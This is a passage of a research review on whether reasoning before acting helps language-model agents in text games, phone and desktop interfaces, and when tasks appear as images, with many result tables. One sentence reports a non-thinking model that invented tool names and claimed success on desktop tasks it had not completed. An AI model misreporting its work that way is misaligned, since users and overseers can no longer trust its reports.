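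The model's confidence in its first choice also seems to matter. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, as it moved through a small maze drawn in text. They stopped its reasoning partway and added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. If training makes an agent surer of its prompt action, this alone would make it harder to sway.

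In the same maze, the reasoning influenced which move the model chose, rather than only justifying a choice it had already made. With four possible moves, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of its reasoning and 0.92 during the last quarter. When Okcu and colleagues paired a prompt with reasoning from another position, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that suited the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that suited the prompt. But the model typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, so much of the text came after the decision.

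### Why training may favour the prompt

Liu, Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it produces a new one. For an action token at position t, an attention head computes

o_t = Σ_i α_{t,i} v_i

Here v_i is the information that token i supplies and α_{t,i} is the weight the head gives it. Training penalises the model when it gives the correct action token a low probability. If L_t is that penalty, then

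∂L_t/∂v_i = α_{t,i} δ_t, where δ_t = ∂L_t/∂o_t

The term δ_t is the same for every earlier token, so each token's share of the correction is proportional to its attention weight. If most of the attention goes to the prompt, training will mainly strengthen the direct route from prompt to action.

In one study, nearly 80% of the attention during action generation fell on the prompt. Direct measurements of the correction signal put the prompt's share between 73% and 85%, depending on the model and environment.

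These figures are totals of attention, and part of the imbalance arises because the prompts are much longer than the reasoning. Total attention is also a poor guide to influence, because a single sentence such as "I have taken the knife, so next I need the sink" can summarize a long history and determine the next command while receiving only a small share of the attention.

The researchers also cite mathematics, medical and science questions with short prompts, where agreement between prompt actions and reasoned actions did not increase during training. But those tests differ from text games in more than prompt length, because a game history often reveals the next command, while a maths problem rarely reveals its answer.

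Their explanation suggests a remedy, which is to train less on the actions. In a random 30% of the training examples, they removed the penalty on the final action and trained only on the reasoning:

L = −Σ_t M(t) log p(y_t | p, y_{<t})

In this formula, p is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t of the reply, and M(t) is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the rest. The model still learned when to stop reasoning, because the penalty still applied to the tag that opens the action.

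The table shows scores out of 1 on unfamiliar tasks after reinforcement learning. In ALFWorld, these tasks were cooling an object and placing two objects, which the agents had not practised.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, standard | Qwen3-4B, masked | Qwen3-8B, standard | Qwen3-8B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| BFCL | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

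Masking added 2 to 8 points on unfamiliar tasks and 0 to 4 on familiar ones. After imitation training with masking, reasoned actions also tended to have a larger advantage over prompt actions in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, as expected if the explanation is right. Results on BFCL were mixed.

But masking might help because it stops the model from memorising actions, however it chooses them. The amount of masking also hardly mattered, which is odd. In imitation training, Qwen3-8B scored between 0.60 and 0.63 in ALFWorld whether the researchers masked 10% or 70% of the examples, compared with 0.55 without masking.

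### A task that the prompt does not give away

The strongest evidence that thoughts can cause a gain comes from a task designed to require them. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which an agent must archive the unlocked log files and leave the locked ones alone. Occasionally, a background job flips a file's lock. It announces which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent can always work this out, but only by combining the starting list with every later announcement and its own commands.

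Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with about 2% with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%.

They then took 400 saved situations for each model and varied the text just before the command. The figures are the percentages of attempts that broke the rule.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
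|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 40 |
| A row of dots as long as the model's own reasoning | 47 | 40 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82 | 40 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 | 16 |
| The model's own reasoning | 6 | 4 |

Some of these percentages come from only a few dozen attempts, but the model's own reasoning did far better than everything else. Placebo text had no effect here, unlike in some of the ReAct experiments. Even a correct table of the locks helped much less than reasoning, so the thoughts must do more than record the state. They also seem to connect the state to what the agent is allowed to do.

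Deleting the thoughts from earlier turns made little difference in eight-turn episodes, as long as the model reasoned again at each turn. In sixteen-turn episodes, keeping them reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. Outdated thoughts could also mislead the model. In 75 cases, the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the job then locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file 31 times if it could see its earlier thoughts and 10 times if it couldn't.

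ALFWorld requires much less of this work. The game describes the result of each command in words, and the prompts that Liu and colleagues used also listed the permitted actions. A trained model can often pick the next command directly from such a prompt, so there is less room for reasoning to help.

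## Does reasoning help agents that operate phone screens?

Reasoning before each action has helped some models operate phone screens and hurt others. The best evidence comes from two 2026 studies that compared models with and without reasoning. In 2024, researchers had tried to get the same benefit from prompts, but much of what helped was information that text worlds already print.

### An early prompt for phone agents

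Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Android in the Zoo*, objected that phone agents kept track of their work as a string of coordinates. An entry such as "click on (0.17, 0.89)" doesn't tell the agent which button it pressed or what happened next. Their method, Chain-of-Action-Thought, has the model write four short texts at each step:

- a description of the screen
- a thought about which action would advance the user's request
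- a description of the chosen action, such as clicking the shopping cart icon
- the result of the action, based on the screenshots before and after it

The last two go into the history that the model reads at the next step.

The test covered 50 phone tasks, using screenshots with set-of-mark labels. It compared the method with a chain-of-action prompt, which relies on the record of past actions, and with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. The figures show accuracy in per cent.

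| Prompt | Qwen-VL-Max | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of action | 44.4 | 47.7 | 62.8 |
| Chain of thought | 49.4 | 52.0 | 64.1 |
| Chain-of-Action-Thought | 52.4 | 54.5 | 73.5 |

GPT-4V gained more than nine points over ordinary chain of thought. The other two models gained about three points, which could be chance with so few tasks.

The new prompt supplies descriptions as well as reasoning, so this test can't separate their effects. Zhang, Wu and colleagues ran a training experiment that can. They trained AUTO-UI, a small model with about a billion parameters, on different combinations of the four texts and measured exact match, the share of steps where both the type of action and its details agree with the recorded action.

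AUTO-UI scored 34.5% without any of the texts. Training it to write a thought, a description of its next action or both produced scores between 32.7% and 36.9%. Giving it a description of its previous action's result raised the score to 48.4%, and adding the thoughts and action descriptions brought no further gain (47.7%). The result descriptions also helped the model recognise when it had finished. Google's kitchen robots had improved in a similar way when their prompt included whether the last skill had worked.

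GPT-4V wrote these descriptions of results and people checked them, so an agent that had to describe its own results would probably gain less.

The same problem affects a test of CogAgent, a larger model that the researchers did not retrain. When they added a thought to its prompt, its exact match rose from 44.5% to 53.3%, which still left nearly half the steps wrong. But human annotators had already checked each thought against the correct action and had GPT-4V rewrite those that didn't fit. The test therefore shows that CogAgent could use a good thought, but not whether it could produce one.

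### Six models with and without reasoning

Zhang, Gao and Xu studied models with built-in reasoning rather than prompts. They compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and four open ones: GLM-4.5V, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, and Qwen3-VL in two sizes, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

On the phone part of ScreenSpot, which tests grounding alone, the effect of reasoning on accuracy ranged from a loss of 29.7 points to a gain of 8.6. Both extremes occurred when the models had to give the centre of the target as a single point. Gemini's accuracy fell from 53% to 23%, while Claude's rose from 6% to 15%. Claude still missed about 85% of targets with reasoning, so its gain is little evidence of whether reasoning helps a model that already clicks accurately. The open models, which used their own preferred formats, changed by −7.8 to +1.1 points.

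Reasoning made much less difference on AndroidControl, where the models choose the next action on a recorded screen. The average gain was 0.75%, and individual results ranged from −3.1 to +4.4 points. Surprisingly, the largest gain came from Claude when it received only a low-level instruction for each step, which leaves the least to work out.

The models differed more clearly on AndroidWorld, where agents carry out whole tasks on an emulated phone. The table averages results across three agent designs, which differ in how they show the screen to the model.

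| Model | Average change in success rate with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.3 |
| GLM-4.5V | +4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −14.3 |

The paper's introduction reports a 6.3-point gain for Claude with set-of-mark screenshots, the design with which it completed 64.7% of the tasks. However, the detailed results show a gain of about 9.5 points for that design, and 6.3 is the average across all three designs.

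Zhang, Gao and Xu also report that reasoning brought no consistent benefit on the hardest tasks. That would count against the idea that reasoning helps when a task needs more planning, but the breakdown by difficulty doesn't fit the overall results. In the breakdown, Claude with set-of-mark screenshots and no reasoning succeeds on 40% of easy tasks, 45% of medium ones and 16% of hard ones. No average of those figures can reach the reported overall rate of 55%. The hard group is also so small that a single task changes its success rate by about five points.

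Even with thinking mode off, Claude writes a sentence or two before acting in most of the transcripts that the researchers print. In one, where its task was to find a pair of Skechers trainers in the Amazon app, it noted that the screen showed a food delivery app, concluded that it had to open Amazon first, and did so. This would have counted as a thought in *ReAct*. Claude's results therefore mainly show what longer reasoning adds to a short explanation, rather than what reasoning adds to none.

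### Tasks lost and gained

A small average effect could mean that reasoning rarely changes the outcome, or that it changes many outcomes in opposite directions. To find out which, Zhang, Gao and Xu compared the results with and without reasoning for each case. A case is "lost" if the model succeeds without reasoning and fails with it, and "gained" if the reverse happens. The net change is the share gained minus the share lost.

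The table shows some of their results for the two commercial models, as percentages of all cases.

| Test | Model | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, centre point | Gemini | 35.3 | 5.6 | −29.7 |
| ScreenSpot, centre point | Claude | 1.0 | 9.6 | +8.6 |
| AndroidControl, task and past actions | Gemini | 9.2 | 8.8 | −0.4 |
| AndroidControl, task and past actions | Claude | 5.8 | 6.8 | +1.0 |
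| AndroidWorld, set-of-mark | Gemini | 12.2 | 10.4 | −1.7 |
| AndroidWorld, set-of-mark | Claude | 0.9 | 10.4 | +9.5 |

Gemini's overall score on AndroidControl was nearly the same with and without reasoning, but the outcome differed in 18% of cases. On AndroidWorld, it differed in almost a quarter. Gemini completed 35% of AndroidWorld tasks without reasoning and 33% with it. Choosing the better mode for each task would have raised its completion rate to 45%.

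That is an upper limit, because reasoning may not have caused all of these changes. An agent can succeed at a phone task on one run and fail on another, especially when the details of the task vary between runs. A second run without reasoning would have shown how many outcomes change anyway, but the table doesn't include one. For Gemini, other differences between the two releases may also have caused some of the changes.

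Claude's result with set-of-mark screenshots is harder to attribute to chance, because it gained 12 tasks and lost only one. With the other two agent designs, it gained 13 and lost 7, and gained 11 and lost 6. Chance could easily produce either of those splits, though all three results are net gains.

### Thinking mode on five phone datasets

Results on static datasets are more negative. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, compared models with and without thinking on five such datasets. AndroidControl counts as two tests because it has both low-level and high-level instructions. The table shows how many exact-match points each model gained or lost with thinking.

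| Model | AndroidControl, low-level | AndroidControl, high-level | GUI-Odyssey | AitZ | CAGUI | HyperTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | −1.8 | −3.2 | −13.8 | −9.1 | +1.5 | −5.8 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | −2.5 | −1.4 | −7.4 | −6.7 | +6.4 | −1.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | −9.2 | −0.7 | −4.0 | −2.9 | +0.8 | −3.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | −6.5 | −0.5 | −3.3 | −3.1 | −1.4 | −5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.8 | −1.8 | −6.8 | −4.3 | −6.2 | −8.9 |
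| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.1 | −2.8 | −4.8 | −5.4 | −7.1 | −6.9 |

Thinking lowered the score in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The MiMo-VL and GUI-Owl results are better evidence than the Qwen3-VL results, because the researchers switched thinking on and off in the same model. The "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-VL were trained separately and may differ in other ways.

The largest loss was on GUI-Odyssey, where MiMo-VL-7B-SFT scored 56.6% with thinking and 70.3% without. With thinking, the model chose the right type of action on 78% of steps instead of 89%, for example scrolling or stopping where the recorded user clicked, so poor clicking can't explain most of the loss.

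GUI-Odyssey is a static benchmark, so it gives the agent a correct history before every step. The agent never has to notice and recover from its own mistakes, which was one way thoughts helped in the household games. Planning may therefore be less of an advantage than expected for tasks that span several apps and take 15 steps on average.

All three exceptions are on CAGUI, a set of 600 tasks in Chinese apps. With thinking, GUI-Owl-7B and MiMo-VL-7B-SFT each gained less than two points, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL gained more than six. Language alone can't explain these gains, since every model did worse with thinking on HyperTrack, which also consists of Chinese apps.

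Qu and colleagues also sampled hundreds of responses for each of 3,438 steps, so their results depend much less on luck in a single run. Reasoning tended to help on steps that a model usually got wrong without it, and to hurt on steps that it usually got right. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because accuracy can only fall on a step that a model always gets right. Still, the pattern is consistent with the gains and losses that Zhang, Gao and Xu found in single attempts.

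Qu and colleagues' scores also show that results on static datasets may not carry over to a working phone. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 54.5% exact match on the static datasets, below the 60.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B without thinking. On AndroidWorld, the smaller thinking model had the higher success rate, at 52.0% compared with 47.6% for the larger model.

### Larger models and desktop screens

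The 52.0% also suggests that the large loss for Qwen3-VL-4B in the other study was partly due to the set-up. Zhang, Gao and Xu saw the model repeat itself while reasoning, and note that the Qwen3-VL results depend heavily on the prompt and output format.

The developers' own results, in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), are more favourable to reasoning. The table gives percentage scores for three larger versions, with the thinking model first and the non-thinking second. The 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time.

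| Test | 30 billion parameters | 32 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro (grounding) | 57.3 / 60.5 | 57.1 / 57.9 | 61.8 / 62.0 |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 55.0 / 54.3 | 63.7 / 57.3 | 62.0 / 63.7 |
| OSWorld (Ubuntu desktop) | 30.6 / 30.3 | 41.0 / 32.6 | 38.1 / 31.6 |
| WindowsAgentArena (Windows desktop) | 24.2 / 24.9 | 42.9 / 30.9 | 32.1 / 28.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 12 points higher with thinking on all three interactive tests. The largest model improved on both desktop tests but not on the phone test, and the 30-billion-parameter model hardly changed on any of the three. Thinking didn't raise any model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test. On a second grounding test, OSWorld-G, only the largest model scored higher with thinking (68.3% against 66.7%). The 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with thinking on both grounding tests,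 so reasoning can help an agent finish more tasks without improving its grounding.

An independent test also found a gain on the desktop. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models five times each on 309 OSWorld tasks. The thinking version completed 30.5% and the non-thinking version 25.4%. The gain was 21 percentage points in the word processor and 10 in the presentation program, but only about one in the Chrome browser.

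The gap grew when Fan and colleagues let both models call text-based software tools as well as click. The thinking model's success rate rose to 34.5%, while the non-thinking model's fell to 19.5%. The non-thinking model made up tool names and more often reported success on tasks it hadn't completed. Fan and colleagues caution that the two models differ in more than their reasoning, so these results don't prove that reasoning caused the gap.

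All the models tested so far both with and without reasoning are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026. Newer models have taken on long phone tasks without a separate grounding model. MobileWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, reports success rates between 42.7% for Qwen3.5 and 63.2% for Seed 2.0 Pro on tasks that use only the interface. But it includes no runs with reasoning off, so the scores don't show how much reasoning contributed.

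Researchers can no longer compare some of the strongest models with and without reasoning. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, notes that users cannot turn off thinking in Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers can still test whether more reasoning helps by varying how much such a model reasons.

*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on desktop scientific software at five effort levels. The model completed 34.8% of tasks at the lowest level and 52.2% at the highest, but the second-highest level did no better than the lowest. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 23 tasks, which would make the gain from lowest to highest just four tasks. The agent also worked through a command line, so part of the gain may be unrelated to reading a screen.

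*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on 125 interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots. Higher reasoning effort helped only some of the four models tested at every effort level. Across ten models at medium effort, those that wrote more reasoning tended to succeed less often. This doesn't show that reasoning caused the failures, because weaker models may need to write more. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the ten, also reasoned before acting, but averaged only 319 tokens per attempt.

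## What happens when the same task is shown as text and as a picture?

Text worlds and phone apps differ in many ways besides the use of pictures, so a fairer test keeps the task the same and changes only how it is shown. Researchers have run such tests with games, written questions and phone apps. Pictures often lower success, though not for every model. There is much less evidence that pictures also reduce the gain from reasoning, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

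These two effects are easy to confuse. Let T_0 and T_1 be a model's success rates on the text version of a task, without and with reasoning, and let I_0 and I_1 be its rates on the version with images. Pictures lower success if I_0 < T_0 or I_1 < T_1. They lower the gain from reasoning if

I_1 − I_0 < T_1 − T_0

In a made-up example, reasoning raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 60% on text and from 20% to 40% on images. The agent scores 20 points lower on images, but reasoning adds 20 points in both versions. Researchers need all four rates to show that pictures reduce the gain from reasoning, and most studies measured only two.

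### The same games with and without images

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six computer games. One, TextWorld, exists only as text. The other five are BabyAI (finding objects in a grid of rooms), Crafter (gathering resources to survive), Baba Is AI (a puzzle in which the player rewrites the rules) and two dungeon games, MiniHack and NetHack. In the text version, the model reads lines such as "a blue box 3 steps right" and names its next action. In the other version, it gets the same description plus an image of the current scene.

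The published averages for the text and picture versions aren't comparable, because only the text average includes TextWorld. This distorts the Gemini results most. Google's safety filter blocked many of the harmless TextWorld prompts, so the researchers gave both Gemini models a score of zero for that game. The averages below cover only the five games with both versions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

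| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 30.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 18.9 | 8.4 |

GPT-4o and the two Llama models scored 8 to 10 points lower with images. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 78% to 62% in BabyAI and from 34% to 19% in Baba Is AI. Claude did better with images, although chance could explain a gain of that size. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that Claude benefited from its training in using computers.

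In most of these games, the models that did worse with images still had the full text description, so the image seems to have distracted them. An agent that gets only a screenshot also loses the description, so these results may understate how much performance drops when a picture replaces the text.

Paglieri and colleagues also tested whether the models did poorly because the graphics were unfamiliar. They redrew Crafter's flat tiles in the 3D style of Minecraft, which is common in images on the web. Six of the seven models scored lower with the new graphics, and Claude dropped from 37 to 25. Unfamiliar graphics therefore don't seem to be the main problem.

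All of these models date from 2024, and they were prompted to give an action without any reasoning. *BALROG* therefore measures whether images lower success, but not whether they change how much reasoning helps. The one model in the study trained to reason, OpenAI's o1-preview, played only NetHack, and only in text.

### Training an agent to reason about what it sees

ALFWorld's household games also have a visual version, which Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) used in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* to train agents with and without chain of thought. They started from LLaVA, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters. At each step, the model received an image and a text prompt listing the permitted commands. The chain-of-thought agents described the situation and reasoned about it before choosing a command, while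 the others wrote only the command.

They trained the same model on four games with numbers or playing cards. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Move a number up or down to a target | 89.4 | 26.9 |
| Make 12 from two cards | 50.0 | 29.9 |
| Make 24 from four cards | 2.3 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| Visual ALFWorld | 21.7 | 16.3 |

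Reasoning clearly helped with two of the number games and made no difference in blackjack. In ALFWorld, it raised the success rate for all six types of task, by between 0.3 and 7.6 points. These are each agent's best scores during training, so they probably overstate how well both versions would do in a fresh test.

The experiment shows that reasoning can help an agent that sees its surroundings in a picture. Zhai and colleagues didn't train a text-only agent, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the gain is smaller than with text. Reasoning added 5.4 points in visual ALFWorld, well below the 11 to 17 points that two newer models gained in the text version, but those models had a different design and weren't trained on the game.

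The agent also acted much as it would in a text world, choosing commands such as "go to shelf 1" from a list instead of clicking. So reasoning can still work when the agent sees pictures instead of text but its commands remain text.

How much reasoning helped also depended on a detail of the training. To adjust the model, reinforcement learning needs to know how probable each action was. When a model writes a thought z before its action a, the usual method multiplies the probabilities of both, which means adding their logarithms. Zhai and colleagues gave the thought less weight:

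log p = λ log π(z | o, v) + log π(a | o, v, z)

Here o is the image, v is the prompt and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Thoughts are much longer than actions, so they would dominate the sum without this change. In ALFWorld, the thought contributed −20.3 on average and the action −0.4.

In the game of moving a number to a target, training worked with λ between 0.3 and 0.5. It failed at 0.1 or less, which nearly removes the thoughts from the calculation, and at 0.7 or more. Reasoning more than tripled the success rate in this game, but a researcher who had tried only one of the failing values could have concluded that it was useless.

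### Questions shown as images

Researchers have compared text and images more closely on written questions, where a model answers once and doesn't act. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as ordinary text and as images of black text on a white background. In a third condition, the model copied the text from the image, then answered the question from its own copy in a separate prompt.

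The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It leaves out two models that scored below 25% on both the text and the images.

| Model | Text | Image | Image, copied out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |

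Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when the question was shown as an image instead of text. It could read the images, since it answered almost every question correctly from its own transcription, but it wrote much less reasoning. Its replies averaged 617 characters for text and 32 for images, because it usually answered the image questions without working them out.

Sun and colleagues then trained the model to reason about images as it did about text. They collected the model's correct solutions to text questions, paired each with an image of the same question, and trained the model to write that solution when given the image. Its accuracy on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, close to its original score on text.

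Images removed much of the benefit of reasoning for this model by stopping it from reasoning at all. In the phone tests, Claude's thinking mode produced at least three times as many tokens as its ordinary mode, so a lack of reasoning doesn't explain the disappointing results there. If images make a model skip its reasoning, a thinking mode that makes it reason should help more with images than with text.

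The effect also depends heavily on the details of the image and the prompt. Three of the five models in the table lost nothing with images. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 94.9% when the whole prompt was an image, but only 4.5% when the instruction was text and the question was an image. Using a different font changed some scores by up to 38 points.

All five models that Sun and colleagues tested answered questions about real scientific papers better when they saw images of the pages than when they read the text. This may be because the models' training included many pages like these and few images of bare maths problems.

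Two other 2026 studies also found that models did worse with images. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), every model scored lower when the questions in MATH-500, a set of maths problems, were shown as images, although the models could recover the text from the images.

*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual words in questions with pictures of the things they name. The models' accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by about 20 with more than one. The loss was much smaller when the pictures showed the written words instead, so recognising an object was harder for the models than reading a word from an image. This may matter for phone screens, where icons often have no written label.

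*TokenSwap* also provides some evidence about the gain from reasoning. Pictures lower that gain if

T_1 − I_1 > T_0 − I_0

The earlier inequality also means that the gap between text and images is wider with reasoning than without. *TokenSwap* found the opposite, a smaller gap for reasoning models than for other models. This suggests that reasoning adds more when the question contains pictures, but models that reason may also be newer or better at recognising images. Changing the prompt did not narrow the gap.

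### Phone apps with different kinds of input

The phone study by Zhang, Gao and Xu comes closest to measuring all four rates for agents, because it tested three agent designs on AndroidWorld. Two were versions of M3A, a multimodal agent, one using set-of-mark screenshots and the other using the accessibility tree. The third was T3A, M3A's text-based counterpart, which also used the accessibility tree. The table shows how many points reasoning added or removed with each design.

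| Model | M3A, set-of-mark | M3A, accessibility tree | T3A, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +9.5 | +5.2 | +4.3 |
| GLM-4.5V | +3.5 | +2.6 | +7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −5.2 | −6.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −22.4 | −12.0 | −8.6 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about two to four points with every design.

Replacing pictures with text doesn't reliably restore the benefit of reasoning. Reasoning helped GLM-4.5V most with T3A, which uses text, but it helped Claude more than twice as much with labelled screenshots as with T3A. It hurt the two Qwen models even with T3A, though less than with screenshots.

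Most of these differences are too small to show whether reasoning helps more with text or with pictures. Claude's net gain from reasoning was 11 tasks with labelled screenshots and 5 with T3A, while GLM-4.5V's was 4 and 9. Chance could produce both patterns. Qwen3-VL-4B is the clearest case of reasoning doing more harm with screenshots, where it lost 26 tasks, compared with 10 with T3A. But the cause may be its repetitive reasoning rather than the picture.

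The completion rates show whether pictures lowered success. These are percentages for the two commercial models.

| Model | M3A, set-of-mark | M3A, accessibility tree | T3A, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, without reasoning | 55.2 | 44.8 | 54.3 |
| Claude, with reasoning | 64.7 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Gemini, without reasoning | 34.8 | 26.0 | 39.5 |
| Gemini, with reasoning | 33.0 | 21.7 | 36.8 |

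Without reasoning, Claude did about equally well with labelled screenshots and with T3A, while Gemini scored about five points higher with T3A. Both models scored 9 to 15 points lower when M3A used the accessibility tree than when T3A did. How an agent prompts its model can evidently matter as much as whether it uses pictures.

None of these designs tests the hardest case, in which the agent must find its own targets in a plain screenshot. Such an agent might gain less from reasoning, especially if reasoning makes its clicks less accurate.

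### Describing the screen to the model

A screenshot may also be hard to use because the model doesn't know what the elements on it do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What's Missing in Screen-to-Action?* by adding written descriptions of important elements to the screenshot. A description might include an icon's position and its likely function, such as opening options for editing or saving a document.

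Five models received correct descriptions, false descriptions or none on AndroidControl's high-level instructions. The table shows the change compared with no description, averaged over the scores for action type, click position and the whole step.

| Model | Correct descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +29.4 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +16.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +18.7 | −3.0 |
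| GUI-Owl-7B | +12.8 | −2.9 |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | +20.7 | −6.2 |

The gains from correct descriptions are large, but some may come from revealing the answer. GPT-4o received the recorded action that counted as correct before choosing which elements to describe. In the full dataset, it reduced an average of about 60 elements per screen to about two. Such a short list shows an agent roughly where to act before it processes the screen.

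GPT-4o mini's scores fit this explanation. Its accuracy in placing clicks rose from 7% to 63%, while its accuracy in choosing the type of action hardly changed (68% to 70%). The descriptions may mostly have supplied coordinates that it couldn't work out. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved more evenly. Its accuracy in choosing the type of action rose from 68% to 86%, so the descriptions also helped some models decide what to do.

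Li, Guo and colleagues say that false descriptions significantly increase failures, but most of the losses were three points or less, so the models evidently didn't follow every description they read. That is reassuring for an agent that writes its own descriptions, since some of them will be wrong. But the false descriptions may have been easy to dismiss if they didn't match the screen.

This experiment tests whether extra text raises success. It doesn't measure how much reasoning helps, because the researchers didn't compare each condition with and without a chain of thought. It also can't show that text is a better format than a picture, because the descriptions may have given the models information they couldn't get from the screenshot.

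Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models to produce the descriptions themselves. Their method, UILoop, has the model locate and describe the important elements, then reason, then act. During reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward for a correct action only if its descriptions are good enough. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 54% of steps right before this training and 76% after it. Without the training, but with correct descriptions provided, it got 72% right.

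Much of that improvement could come from practice with phone tasks in general. Comparing versions of the training better shows what the descriptions contributed. Rewarding the model for explaining what elements do, as well as for locating and using them, raised the share of correct steps by 13.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 11.1 for the smaller one. Describing the screen may therefore be a useful part of a phone agent's reasoning, at least when training checks the descriptions.

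### Remembering a screen as text or as an image

In *Learning How to Remember*, Roh, Park and colleagues (2026) made a more tightly controlled comparison. At each step, their phone agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, received the current screen as an image, along with an example of a past screen and the action that had worked there. The researchers showed the past screen as either a text description or a screenshot, using the same examples in both conditions.

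The table shows the percentage scores on three benchmarks. The first two are static and the third is interactive.

| Past example | AITW | LearnGUI | MobileMiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 23.5 | 58.7 |
| Text | 48.8 | 35.6 | 53.3 |
| Image | 49.3 | 37.4 | 57.6 |
| Text and image | 47.1 | 26.9 | 60.9 |

Images gave slightly better results than text on all three benchmarks, so converting a screen to text doesn't necessarily make it easier for a newer model to use. The better format also changed from step to step. Images had a larger advantage on crowded screens, where a text description is more likely to leave out layout details.

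On LearnGUI, giving the agent both text and an image of the same past screen produced a much lower score than giving it either one alone. Similarly, GPT-4o played worse in *BALROG* when it received an image in addition to a complete text description. Roh and colleagues didn't vary how much the agent reasoned, so their results concern only success. They got the best score on every benchmark by training a small additional model to choose text or an image at each step. This approach scored 51.4% on AITW, 38.1% on LearnGUI and 63.0% on MobileMiniWoB++.

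## Why does reasoning make clicks less accurate?

An agent can choose the right button and still miss it when clicking. Reasoning harms performance most consistently in grounding, the step of locating the target on the screen. In experiments with small vision-language models, reasoning beforehand lowered grounding accuracy by up to six points. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but most are still conjectures, and some models click more accurately when they reason.

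### The same model with and without reasoning

Three studies each compared reasoning with direct answers, using the same base model for both. *GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of a model to reason before drawing a box around the target, and another to draw it immediately. *UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison with a smaller model. *GUI-Libra* (Yang and colleagues) trained each model on both kinds of answer, then used the prompt to switch reasoning on or off.

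All three started from Qwen2.5-VL and tested on ScreenSpot-v2. The table shows the percentage of answers that fell inside the target.

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 7 billion | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | 3 billion | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 billion | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 7 billion | 81.4 | 85.6 |

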